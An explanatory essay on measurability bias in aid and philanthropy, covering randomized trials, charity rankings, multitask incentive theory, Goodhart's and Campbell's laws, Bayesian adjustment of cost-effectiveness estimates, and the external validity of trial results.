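# Measurability bias in evidence-based aid and philanthropy, and what it predicts about AI

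## What is the charge of measurability bias, and what is it aimed at?

Measurability bias means giving more money, effort or credit to an option than its expected value warrants because its results are easier to measure. Expected value is the average of an option's possible results, weighted by how likely each is. Measurability bias is a long-running complaint about foreign aid. From about 2000, economists began to test anti-poverty programmes much as medical researchers test drugs, aid agencies came to manage by numerical targets, and a new sort of charity evaluator ranked charities by how much good they did per dollar. Critics said these methods pulled money and talent towards things like bed nets and vaccinations, whose effects researchers can count. They said courts, civil services and economic growth lost out, although their effects may be far larger. There is now a similar worry about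 AI, because developers train many models on tasks that a computer can mark automatically.

### How a trial works

A randomized controlled trial (RCT, or simply trial) assigns a programme by chance and compares those who got it with those who did not. An invented case shows what chance contributes. Suppose a ministry offers schools a maths tutor and half of the schools apply. A year later the schools with tutors average 58 marks out of 100 and the rest average 49. The gap of 9 marks looks like the value of a tutor. But the schools that applied had keener head teachers, and would have averaged 55 with no tutor at all. The 9 marks therefore break down like this:

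58 − 49 = (58 − 55) + (55 − 49) = 3 + 6

The tutor accounts for 3 marks. The other 6 are selection bias, the difference between the two groups that would have existed anyway. But nobody observes the 55, because a school either had a tutor that year or did not.

Suppose the ministry instead assigns tutors by lottery. Both groups then have roughly the same mix of keen and indifferent schools, so the selection term shrinks towards zero. If a tutor adds the same 3 marks at every school, the schools that won the lottery average 55 and those that lost average 52. The difference of 3 estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference a programme makes across the people in a trial. With only a few schools, the groups can still differ by chance, so researchers want many.

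The word "average" matters in that definition, because an average gain of 3 marks could mean that every pupil gained 3, or that a third of them gained 9 and the rest nothing. *Research to help the world's poor* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2019) describes an early Kenyan school trial in which extra textbooks made no difference to learning overall. If they helped anyone, they helped only the very best pupils.

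A vaccination trial in rural India by the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues is an example of the method at its best. Staff at health centres were often absent, so the researchers gave some villages, picked at random, a mobile clinic whose staff reliably turned up. In the comparison villages 6 per cent of children were fully immunised, compared with 18 per cent in villages with the mobile clinic. In a further group of villages, which got the clinic plus a bag of lentils for families who had a child vaccinated, the figure was 39 per cent.

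The lentils also cut the cost per vaccination from $56 to $28, because a mobile clinic costs much the same to run whether few families come or many. This is a small example of cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares options by how much of an outcome they achieve for the money spent. Ranking a vaccine against a tuberculosis drug requires a common unit, usually the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which equals one year of full health lost to early death or illness.

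### How trials and rankings rose

Agricultural researchers were randomizing crop plots a century ago, and medicine took up the method in earnest after the Second World War. Economists first used it to study social policy in rich countries. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Understanding Development and Poverty Alleviation* (2019), lists American experiments on a negative income tax, health insurance, welfare reform and preschool, all before the boom in development economics. Governments later created institutions to find out "what works". The United States Department of Education set up its What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to grade studies of teaching methods, and the British government launched a What Works Network for several areas of domestic policy in 2013.

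The move to running trials in poor countries began more casually. In the early 1990s academic economists were already worrying about how to separate a policy's effect from everything else happening at the same time. Michael Kremer, a young American economist, was on holiday in the part of Kenya where he had once taught when a friend who worked for a charity mentioned having to pick seven schools for a child sponsorship programme. Kremer suggested choosing fourteen and drawing lots. He told this story in a conversation that Ogden (2026) reprinted in *Michael Kremer's Approach To Economics*, and said it persuaded him that researchers could run trials cheaply with charities, without waiting for a government to commission a multimillion-dollar evaluation.

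Institutions followed within a decade. Banerjee, Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded the Poverty Action Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003, and it was renamed the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) in 2005. The economist Dean Karlan co-founded a sister organisation, Innovations for Poverty Action, at about the same time, to help researchers run trials abroad. J-PAL says in *About us* that its network has more than 900 researchers. Rachel Glennerster, a former J-PAL director, later became chief economist of Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), so the movement also had people inside the agencies.

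Private giving moved in a similar direction. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. By their account in GiveWell's *Our Story*, they and a group of friends in finance wanted to know where to donate, found little public information on whether charities' work succeeded, and were refused when they asked private foundations to share what they had learned. GiveWell published its reasoning and recommended a short list of charities. It drew on trials but did not run them, and its main product was the ranking.

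In 2019 Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer shared the Nobel prize in economics "for their experimental approach to alleviating global poverty". J-PAL estimated that programmes scaled up after its researchers evaluated them had reached more than 400 million people, a figure the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences repeated at the time. That number doesn't measure how much each person gained or how many would have been reached without the research.

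### Three different complaints

People who accuse this movement of measurability bias may mean any of the following:

- (a) Researchers study what they can randomize.
- (b) Funders pay for what they can measure.
- (c) The measure replaces the goal.

A critic can hold one of these and reject the others, and evidence for one does little to establish the rest.

Trialists accept that their method splits large questions into smaller ones that a field experiment can answer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences praised the laureates for doing this with the question of how to build up skills and knowledge in poor countries. Critics of the research object that the method leaves out questions that experiments can't answer. A researcher can randomly choose which villages get lentils, but nobody can randomly choose which countries get a trade policy or an honest judiciary. If the profession comes to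 treat a trial as the mark of serious work, these topics may lose their best researchers.

The defence has some substance. Kremer gave Ogden the example of whether clinics should charge patients. In a trial of deworming pills, 75 per cent of parents gave them to their children when the pills were free, and 18 per cent did so when they cost less than a dollar, a heavily subsidised price. Later trials of other preventive care found the same sensitivity to price. The World Bank had long advocated user fees for health, and Kremer credits these results with helping to change its position. He has a stake in the claim, but the example fairly shows that small trials can bear on a large policy. Trialists have not avoided politics entirely, either. DFID gave J-PAL and Innovations for Poverty Action $16 million for research on governance, crime and conflict. Settling the matter would require knowing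 what development economists worked on before and after trials arrived, and whether growth and government actually received less attention.

Some of the best testimony on how measurability affects funding comes from inside the movement. In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, Karnofsky (2012) recalled that from 2007 to 2011 GiveWell had looked for giving opportunities with solid empirical proof of cost-effectiveness, and had ended up with a small set of programmes, concentrated in global health and nutrition. He thought those fields were "particularly amenable to meaningful data and analysis", and that other sectors were very far from having such data, perhaps because of "the inherent difficulty of measurement". This is nearly the mechanism that the critics describe, in which requiring proof leads to a portfolio of health programmes.

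This is still not proof of bias, which by definition requires that measured options get more than their expected value warrants. Bed nets might be among the best things a donor can buy even if every alternative were equally easy to study. Evidence also has a value of its own, because it lets a donor drop what fails. Proving the charge would take figures on how much money trials and rankings moved, and some estimate of what the neglected options would have returned. That estimate is hard to get because the options were neglected. By 2012, Karnofsky had already concluded that holding out for proven programmes meant missing a lot of potential impact, and GiveWell was widening its search.

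The complaint that the measure replaces the goal is about how people behave inside organisations, and it doesn't depend on randomization. An aid agency that wants fair courts might report a proxy, a measurable stand-in for its goal, such as the number of judges it has trained. After a few years of such reports, its staff may plan around training courses and stop asking whether anyone gets a fair hearing. Testing this complaint requires comparing what officials do under targets with what they do when they have more freedom.

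Randomized trials can help correct this bias. A charity that counted textbooks delivered in Kenya would have reported a success, and it took a trial to find that the children had learned no more. Lenders expanded microcredit (very small loans to poor households) across many countries amid great optimism, but a trial in the Indian city of Hyderabad then found rather small gains in investment by existing businesses and no gain in household consumption at 18 or 36 months. Both critics and defenders have obscured the difference between counting what was delivered and testing whether it helped by lumping randomized trials together with the results agenda, the practice of managing aid by numerical targets and reported results.

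### Critics and defenders

The best-known critic is Angus Deaton, who won the economics Nobel himself in 2015 and whose insistence on household data helped lead to the trialists' work. In *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* he grants that trials have produced much useful work, but argues that they have no unique advantages over other methods and that finding out what works is "in itself a deeply inadequate basis for policy". He worries most there about the ethics of experimenting on very poor people. That objection is serious, but it is not about measurability and would stand even if trials covered every topic in proportion to its importance.

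Lant Pritchett, a development economist who spent years at the World Bank, argues that trials distracted the field from the growth and state-building that account for most poverty reduction. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID) under George W. Bush, blames auditors and budget offices for crowding out the agency's most valuable work by demanding countable results. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright asks whether a result found in one place, time and population holds where someone wants to use it, a question known as external validity.

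The three laureates and Glennerster take the other side, holding that careful answers to modest questions add up. Banerjee and Duflo also argue that the method bears on growth. In poor countries some firms use the latest technology while others in the same trade use outdated methods, and they argue that this waste may be large enough to help explain why whole countries are poor. If so, finding out why individual firms and farmers pass up good investments, which trials can do, is a step towards explaining national income. GiveWell's founders defend rankings on the humbler ground that donors deserve to know what their money does.

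### Where things stand in 2026

The argument developed over decades when aid was mostly rising. In 2025 the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). After adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, that was 23.1 per cent less than the year before, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three-quarters of the total drop. The two agencies at the centre of the dispute over targets no longer exist as independent bodies. Donald Trump's administration cancelled 83 per cent of USAID's programmes and ended its independence, and Britain had already merged DFID into its foreign ministry in 2020.

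The OECD projects in *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) that net aid will fall another 6.9 per cent this year, to $152 billion, the lowest since 2014. Robin Davies, a former Australian aid official, is more pessimistic in the Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* (2026). His central forecast for 2028 is about 40 per cent below the 2023 peak, and he points out that the OECD's previous projection for 2025 was about $19 billion too high.

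Health, probably the most thoroughly measured part of aid, faces the steepest projected cuts of any sector, between 29 and 46 per cent from 2024 to 2026 and up to 59.6 per cent for malaria control. The OECD made these projections by applying each donor's 2024 spending pattern to its reduced total, so they do not show whether donors singled health out or spared it, or whether good evidence protected it. Health does badly in them largely because the countries that cut most, above all the United States, used to spend heavily on it.

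Nancy Qian, an economist at Northwestern University, warns in Kellogg Insight's *Foreign Aid at a Crossroads* (2026) that the USAID cancellations also risked dismantling the monitoring and data systems used to tell effective programmes from ineffective ones.

The World Bank (2026) named Kremer its chief economist, with effect from 1 October. He succeeds Indermit Gill and, according to Nairametrics' *World Bank appoints Nobel laureate Michael Kremer as Chief Economist* (2026), is the first economist to join the bank after winning a Nobel. His work extends beyond randomised trials. With Glennerster he proposed the advance market commitment, a promise by donors to buy a vaccine at an agreed price if firms will supply it, and he helped to launch one worth $1.5 billion for a pneumococcal vaccine. Randomising villages could not have shown whether that would work.

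Ogden finds Kremer's appointment ironic. A decade ago Kremer belonged to a group of "upstart" economists, charities and funders who promoted measurable programmes such as deworming and cash transfers, challenging a World Bank orthodoxy centred on the wider economy. He takes over the bank's research just as industrial and energy policy return to the top of the development agenda.

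## Why do funders and researchers favour what is easy to measure?

A donor can believe that honest courts matter more than bed nets and still end up paying for bed nets. This can happen whenever results are rewarded and one option's results are easier to count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the same problem among employees. It deals with pay in companies and schools, not aid, but its model is the clearest account of this incentive.

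### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had mostly studied workers with a single task, for whom the main drawback of a bonus is that it makes their pay depend partly on luck. Real jobs have several parts, and an employer can usually measure some better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills tested.

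Here is an invented case. An aid worker will gladly give a project 10 hours a week for a fixed wage, and doesn't mind how she splits them. She can vaccinate children, which her employer can count, or help the district health office run its clinics better, which nobody can count. An hour of vaccinating does 1 unit of good and an hour at the office does 3. Her employer asks for an even split and gets:

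5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20

The employer then offers a bonus for vaccinating. It draws 14 hours a week out of her, and all of them go to vaccinating, because every hour at the office now costs her money:

14 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 14

She works 40 per cent longer but does 30 per cent less good. Yet the employer's records show that her vaccinating hours nearly tripled, from 5 to 14, so the bonus looks like a great success.

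Past a certain point, each extra hour is a burden to the worker, and she takes it on only if the pay makes up for it. The burden is the same whichever task she spends the hour on, so she will divide her time only if both tasks pay at the same rate. The employer can't pay extra for work that nobody can measure, so if the employer wants any of that work, vaccinating must pay nothing extra either, which means a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that a fixed wage is best under these conditions if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even when the worker doesn't mind risk.

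Office work is not that essential in the example, so the answer depends on the numbers. If an hour at the office did less than 1.8 units of good, the bonus would do better than the even split, ignoring the cost of the bonus.

The example also assumes that she turns up. Staff at the Indian health centres in the vaccination trial often didn't. If she gave only 4 hours on a fixed wage, an even split would yield 8, and the bonus would be well worth paying. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general version also allows for tasks that make each other easier, which strengthens the case for rewarding the measured one. For instance, regular vaccination days might force a clinic to keep proper records. The sort of office a funder is dealing with therefore matters a great deal. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used a related test to sort government agencies, asking whether outsiders can observe their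 work and its results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the jobs as a remedy, so that one worker gets the measurable tasks and strong incentives, and another gets the rest and a fixed wage. An aid agency could do the same with separate teams for bed nets and courts. This helps only if nobody compares the two teams by their measurable results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of American companies as evidence. Electronics firms that found it hard to measure what each salesperson sold tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents. In fast food, franchise holders kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. These patterns fit the model but may have other explanations, and the evidence comes from firms that pay commissions. Aid officials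 rarely earn bonuses, and the nearest equivalent, next year's budget or a promotion, may influence them less strongly.

### When the measure goes bad

In the example, an hour of vaccinating still does 1 unit of good after the bonus is introduced, and all the harm comes from neglecting the office. Rewards can also make the measure itself unreliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to the state's basic skills test to improve her own rating. Marks obtained that way don't show what the pupils know.

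The best-known statement of this problem comes from central banking. In the 1970s several central banks set policy using monetary targets, and the statistical relationships they relied on broke down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the targets the banks had chosen. Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. By his own account, reproduced in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he offered it as a humorous, throwaway line at a conference in Sydney in 1975. People now use the name far more loosely, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of failure that it covers.

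Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Donald Campbell, the American social psychologist behind the law, championed experiments, though opponents of targets often quote him. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) complained about an American schools programme that paid for five anthropologists to study one town for five years. They arrived after the programme had started and had no comparable town to study, so he doubted that they could tell what it had changed. He was worried about relying too heavily on a few numbers. When staff, clients and neighbours disagree with the figures, he wrote, evaluators should treat the figures as suspect until they understand why. That seems a better rule than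 trusting either the figures or the people by default, though it takes more work than reading the figures alone.

### What funders and researchers get out of it

An aid agency that runs a bad project may never hear about it, or may hear and suffer nothing, whereas a shop that sells bad bread loses customers. Deaton makes this point in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* when he compares aid with welfare programmes in rich countries. Poor Americans can at least vote, he writes, but people who receive aid have no influence over the donors. Taxpayers and legislators do have influence, but they are thousands of miles away and can't see the project. Officials have to report something to them, and a count of children vaccinated is easy to report and understand.

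Counting also makes it clear who should get the credit. A foundation that buys all the nets in a district can fairly say it protected the people who sleep under them. If it joins a government and five other donors in reforming the courts, and the courts improve after ten years, nobody can say what share of the improvement its money bought. A funder that has to justify itself every year will find the nets more attractive, even if it suspects court reform would do more good.

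The preference for what is easy to measure predates randomized trials in aid. Deaton describes how, decades ago, economists devised careful and sometimes elaborate methods for valuing World Bank projects in countries where tariffs and price controls had distorted prices. Lending officials had little use for these methods because their incentive was to move money quickly. What counted was the amount lent, which is about as easy to measure as anything in development.

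Trials aren't free of the funder's interests either. Deaton says funders who have spent large sums on a trial often press the researchers to find at least one subgroup for whom the programme worked. A researcher who checks twenty subgroups of a useless programme should expect about one to look like a success by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Some funders hope that numbers will protect their budgets. Todd Moss's *More evidence won't save development* reports calls for many more trials after the dismantling of USAID, from people who think legislators will defend aid once they see proof that it works. Moss, who works on electricity in poor countries, thinks this is naive and doubts that a thousand more studies would have moved Republicans in Congress. One of his readers added that PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, was cut despite superb, well-documented results. These are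 opinions about a single episode, and a budget that survived because of its evidence would have drawn less attention. But they give some reason to think that funders overestimate how well evidence protects their budgets.

A better reason to insist on measurement is that it encourages honesty. If donors gave to whichever charity claimed the highest expected value, charities would have a strong incentive to make large claims and no incentive to reveal how their work was going. Karnofsky made this point in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). A donor who insists on checkable results may sometimes pass over a better project, but gives every charity a reason to keep proper records. That may justify some loss on individual grants, though nobody seems to have worked out how much.

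For researchers, the rewards are publication and promotion. Moss lists only three things trials are good for: evaluating an experiment whose treatment researchers can randomize and isolate, producing academic publications, and getting tenure. His more serious example is a trial in western Kenya by the economists Catherine Wolfram, Ken Lee and Ted Miguel. They randomized connections to the electricity grid among very poor households and found that after two or three years the households used little power and showed little benefit. Moss has heard people conclude from this that electricity isn't worth bothering with.

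Moss thinks the researchers studied household electricity connections because a trial could detect an effect there, even though there was little reason to expect one. He repeats a friend's comparison with the old joke about the man who looks for his lost keys under the lamp post because the light is better there. Poor people earn their living on farms and in workshops, and connecting their homes does little to help with that work. Reliable power for industry can't be tested in a randomized trial because no business would agree to suffer blackouts for a study.

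The example is less damning than Moss intends. Kenya was spending money on rural connections, so it was useful to learn that they don't quickly make households richer. Moss says the result is a good argument for prioritising businesses in towns. Readers, not the researchers, made the mistake of treating a finding about household connections as a finding about electricity in general.

Moss and Deaton offer testimony about incentives, not data on publications or careers. Their testimony is plausible because Deaton has spent decades in the profession and Moss counts some trialists among his favourite people. It doesn't imply that trials are the lazy choice, since Deaton notes that trials often require researchers to collect their own data and track people over years, which takes an immense amount of time. In return, a trial gives a young economist a result that referees know how to judge.

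### The word "rigorous"

Deaton recounts discussing a series of development trials with a senior funding manager at a large foundation. The manager cheerfully admitted that the results had limited application and that some were probably wrong. "Being wrong did not appear to conflict with being rigorous," Deaton writes. The manager was untroubled because he considered trials more rigorous than any other method.

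This anecdote about an unnamed manager comes from a critic, Deaton, who is unsure what the manager was thinking. The manager may have supposed that a rigorous result would hold elsewhere, or he may have believed that every other method was worse, which would be a respectable reason for funding trials if it were true. Deaton complains that "rigorous" and "scientific" have become code words for trials, and that people use them without looking at how good a particular study is.

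In one of his examples, two of four villages will get a programme. Left to themselves, the village elders might bid or bribe their way in, and the two keenest villages would get it. Researchers draw lots to avoid this selection bias. But there are only six ways to choose two villages out of four, so a lottery will pick those same two one time in six. The comparison is then just as lopsided, even though the study is a randomized trial. Larger trials suffer much less from this, but a ranking that puts every trial above every other kind of study doesn't account for size.

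Such a ranking turns a preference for good evidence into measurability bias. Court reform has been tested in few, if any, trials. A funder who demands "rigorous evidence", and means trials, will treat it as having no evidence, even though there may be case studies, court records and the experience of several countries to draw on. A sensible funder would give weak evidence a little weight, and there is a formula for calculating how much.

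### When the measured option really is better

Karnofsky's 2011 article criticised some donors for roughly estimating how much good each dollar would do and giving to whatever had the highest estimate, however shaky it was. He thought this was a mistake even if the guesses were too low as often as they were too high. A restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding 10 imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with 3 five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and one with 100 scores about 4.88.

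Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed a version that used the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. A donor begins with a prior, which is what they would expect of an option before seeing any estimate for it. The prior has a mean and a variance, and the variance describes how widely the true values of such options spread around the mean. The estimate has an error variance, which describes how far off it is likely to be. If both follow the normal bell curve, the best combined guess is an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

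adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

The donor starts at the prior mean and moves part of the way towards the estimate. The fraction is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the estimate's error variance. Suppose that a typical programme does 1 unit of good per dollar and the prior variance is 1. Trials of bed nets produce an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 0.25. For court reform, multiplying several guesses together gives an estimate of 20 with an error variance of 19.

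| Option | Estimate | Error variance | Prior variance | Fraction of the way to the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| Court reform | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Court reform, wider prior | 20 | 19 | 9 | 0.32 | about 7.1 |

With the same prior for both, the nets have a comfortably higher expected value, although the raw estimate for the courts was five times as high. A donor who picks the nets here is maximising expected value on the better evidence, not showing a bias towards what is measurable. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the article, made the related point that it was really an argument against calculating expected value badly, not against maximising it.

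The last row uses the same evidence, but the donor now thinks that court reforms differ from one another much more than health programmes do, and the courts come out at twice the value of the nets. The two options tie when the prior variance for courts is about 2.7. Raising the prior variance for the nets to 9 as well would only increase their value from 3.4 to about 3.9. The prior has little effect when the evidence is strong, so the argument over priors is nearly all about the options that are hard to measure.

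There is reason to think that reforms to things like courts vary widely in their effects. Most may achieve nothing while a few change how a country works. That pattern is the usual argument for hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few that succeed. A bell curve fits this pattern badly. Ord said that the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries doesn't follow even a lopsided version of the curve, because some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost.

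*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, pressed this further. In one of Karnofsky's illustrations, the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. That prior makes a true value of 10 less likely than a true value of 0 by a factor of about 10²², and hardly any evidence could overcome such odds. The reply argues that when an estimate is that far from the prior's mean, one should suspect the prior or the supposed accuracy of the estimate.

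The court example has the same weakness. With a prior variance of 1, an estimate as high as 20 should turn up about once in 100,000 attempts. If one does turn up, either court reforms vary more than the donor thought, which favours the courts, or the estimate was calculated less carefully than the donor assumed, which favours the nets. The formula doesn't show which explanation is right.

The reply nevertheless accepts Karnofsky's basic point, and illustrates it with an example that doesn't assume a bell curve. Suppose an invention has almost exactly even chances of being worth 0 or 1, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise names one of the three values at random, reports that it is worth 100. The report makes that value about four times as likely as before, but the chance is still only about 4 in 10,000. The invention's expected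 value rises from 0.51 to about 0.54, so someone who paid 100 for it because of the report would overpay enormously.

Karnofsky's critics at the time disagreed with him mostly about priors. David Barry, a commenter on the article, tried to reconstruct the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that relied more heavily on published cost-effectiveness figures. He assumed that a figure of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, described one of the best 5 per cent of such charities. If charities treating the disease differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, an average one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the average is about $4,500. A wider spread makes the average charity look worse because the published figure describes only the best. Barry was guessing at what each side believed, but on his account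 they could agree about all the evidence and still reach estimates that differed by a factor of 17.

Even the measured option's error is bigger than it looks. The error variance of 0.25 for bed nets covers the chance of an unlucky trial, but not the chance that the nets will work less well in the next country or that the people who calculated the cost made mistakes. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such figures for aid. Karnofsky said that the more his staff dug into an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. If the true error variance for the nets is 1, their adjusted value falls from 3.4 to 2.5, and the courts need a smaller spread to beat them.

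Measurability bias and proper caution can therefore lead to the same grant. They differ in what the donor assumes about the spread of true values, and in whether that assumption is reasonable. Some businesses can check this assumption. Internet companies run thousands of randomized tests of small product changes, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use all the results to improve the estimate for each change. The spread also affects how a company should test. According to *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the best strategy depends on whether most of the gains come from typical innovations or from rare, unpredictable large successes.

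A donor doesn't have measured results from a thousand court reforms, because courts are hard to measure. The spread of results is therefore hardest to learn for the options where it matters most. Karnofsky thought that writing down his prior as a formula could make it much less accurate, and preferred to state his intuition openly and let others argue with it. He also admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. That is a real danger for a foundation whose staff already prefer results they can report, and an outsider looking at its grants would have trouble telling whether the staff had used good judgement or made excuses.

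## How far does a trial's result carry beyond the place where it was run?

A donor who buys bed nets for a district where nobody has tested them relies on trials from somewhere else, as does an education minister who cuts class sizes because of an experiment in Tennessee. Economists say that an estimate has internal validity if it is right for the people in the study, and external validity if it is also right for people elsewhere. Randomization helps a great deal with internal validity but does nothing to ensure external validity.

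### No gold standard

Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, granted that under ideal conditions a trial gives a convincing estimate of a programme's average effect. But he argued that trials achieve this with a focus too narrow and too local to show what works in development. He quoted Cartwright's line that "there is no gold standard" and held that trials deserve the same scrutiny as any other study.

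In *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Angus Deaton criticizes the habit of ranking evidence by method, with trials at the top. Under such a ranking, a trial can qualify as good evidence even if it is small, many subjects dropped out, or the subjects are quite unlike the people the policy is for. Observational studies, in which researchers compare people without assigning them to anything, are excluded even if they are large, careful and about the right people. When a trial and an observational study give different results, economists who trust the ranking don't have to find out why.

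Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, imagine a school principal in a poor part of Brooklyn who turns to the What Works Clearinghouse for ideas. Because its standards disqualified any study that didn't randomize, she would find trials from Boise, Idaho, but miss careful non-randomized research on schools much more like hers.

Few economists would defend such a mechanical rule, and Pritchett and Sandefur expected readers to accuse them of attacking a straw man, so they gave real examples. In 2008 Banerjee and Ruimin He listed proven programmes that they thought the World Bank should expand around the world. One was smaller classes, based on evidence from Israel, where an old rule capping classes at 40 pupils lets economists compare schools just above and just below the cap. When other economists later applied the method to similar rules elsewhere, they found that pupils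 in larger classes did worse in Bolivia, as in Israel, but appeared to do better in Bangladesh, by an implausibly large amount.

Deaton also objects to calling any study externally valid or invalid. Researchers can perfectly estimate the average effect in the villages they studied, and the figure may still be useless in the next province. In that case, he finds no fault with the study and blames whoever applied the figure there without a reason to think it would hold.

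### Who was in the trial

In 2009 the econometrician Guido Imbens published a commentary on Deaton's lecture. Deaton had warned that when researchers adjust a small trial's result for things like pupils' earlier marks, to make the estimate more precise, they can bias it if the programme affects people differently. Imbens replied that researchers can remove the bias by sorting people into groups with the same characteristics and comparing treated with untreated people inside each group. Deaton accepted this, but said that it gives up some of the precision and tempts researchers to search for groups that give a flattering result unless they fix the groups in advance. He made no substantive changes to his original arguments.

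Results by group are also what an official needs in order to use a trial somewhere else, because the average effect is a weighted sum:

average effect = (share of group 1 × effect on group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect on group 2) + …

Education researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations of pupils' marks. A gain of 0.1 or 0.2 is worth reporting, and a year of schooling is worth roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Suppose a tutoring programme raises the marks of pupils who have fallen behind by 0.4 and does nothing for the rest. In a district where 75 per cent of pupils are behind, the average effect is

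0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.30

and where only 25 per cent are behind it is

0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.10

Trials in the two districts would give different answers, and both would be right. An official in the second district who relied on the first district's result of 0.30 would expect three times the gain she got. If the researchers had reported the two groups separately, she could have weighted each group's result by its share of her own district and arrived at 0.10. Deaton recommends designing trials with this in mind.

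If researchers report only a trial's average effect, officials elsewhere cannot reweight the results to fit their own population. Pritchett (2021), in *Let’s Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, cites a 2018 article by Deaton and Cartwright for the point that the average is the only feature of a programme's effect that a trial estimates without bias. A good average can therefore hide harm to most households if a few benefit greatly.

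Reweighting works only if the trial included people from every group that matters. The arthritis drug Opren did very well in trials restricted to people aged 18 to 65. Most people with that kind of pain are older, and when doctors gave them the drug, a significant number died of liver and kidney failure, and it came off the market. In the formula's terms, old people had a share of zero in the trials and a large share among the patients, so nobody knew the drug's effect on the group that mattered most. The philosopher John Worrall used this case to argue that doubts about generalizing from trials are practical. He was replying to Banerjee, who had compared them to David Hume's puzzle about whether past experience can ever justify a prediction.

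The effect on each group also has to be the same in both places, and this is harder to check. Pritchett and Sandefur illustrate the problem with the extra pay that comes with each additional year of education. It averages about 8 per cent across 128 surveys, but it is below 3 per cent in countries such as Egypt and Yemen and close to 15 per cent in South Africa and Rwanda. Urban residents gain nearly one percentage point more than rural residents, so adjusting for the urban share of the population can change a prediction by at most about one point, while the gap between these countries is about 12. These are observational figures for wage earners only, and living in a town is one of many characteristics that might matter. Still, a trial run in one country cannot measure how much the effect depends on the country.

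### Who ran the programme

The best-known example comes from a single country, Kenya. A trial there had found that hiring teachers on short contracts helped pupils. Tessa Bold and colleagues then ran a second trial as the programme expanded, with a charity running it in some places and the government in others. Pritchett reports that the charity's version did about as well as the original, while the government's had no effect.

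Reweighting the pupils could not have predicted this, since both versions served Kenyan pupils. If a charity runs the trial and a ministry runs the policy, the trial tests a programme that the ministry will not deliver. Eva Vivalt compared evaluations of the same types of programme and also found that average results differed between governments and other organisations. She found large variation in general, and Pritchett thinks her work persuaded most economists to stop expecting each type of programme to have a single effect.

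Even the same staff can get different results in different settings. In the Indian state of Bihar, government teachers taught a remedial method at a summer camp, and pupils made the large gains that a charity had achieved with it. When the teachers used the method in their own schools during the school year, it failed. In Tanzania, paying teachers for pupils' results worked better in schools that also received grants.

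Critics of trials often cite the Kenyan result, which Bold and colleagues found by randomizing. Simply comparing the charity's schools with the government's would have left the usual doubt about whether the schools were alike. Pritchett and Sandefur themselves ask for "orders of magnitude more use of randomization", provided that aid organisations run the trials on their own programmes as they go and stop treating a result from one country as a finding about the world.

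Trial results can also mislead because the places and organisations that run trials are not typical. Pritchett makes this point, citing Hunt Allcott's work on site selection. An agency that suspects its programme is weak has good reason to refuse an evaluation, so the first results may come disproportionately from the best-run agencies. Large field experiments in development cluster in countries that are peaceful, democratic and very poor. Medicine has a similar problem. Deaton describes a procedure that was tested in carefully selected hospitals. In ordinary practice, so many more patients died than in the trials that the procedure was no longer worth adopting.

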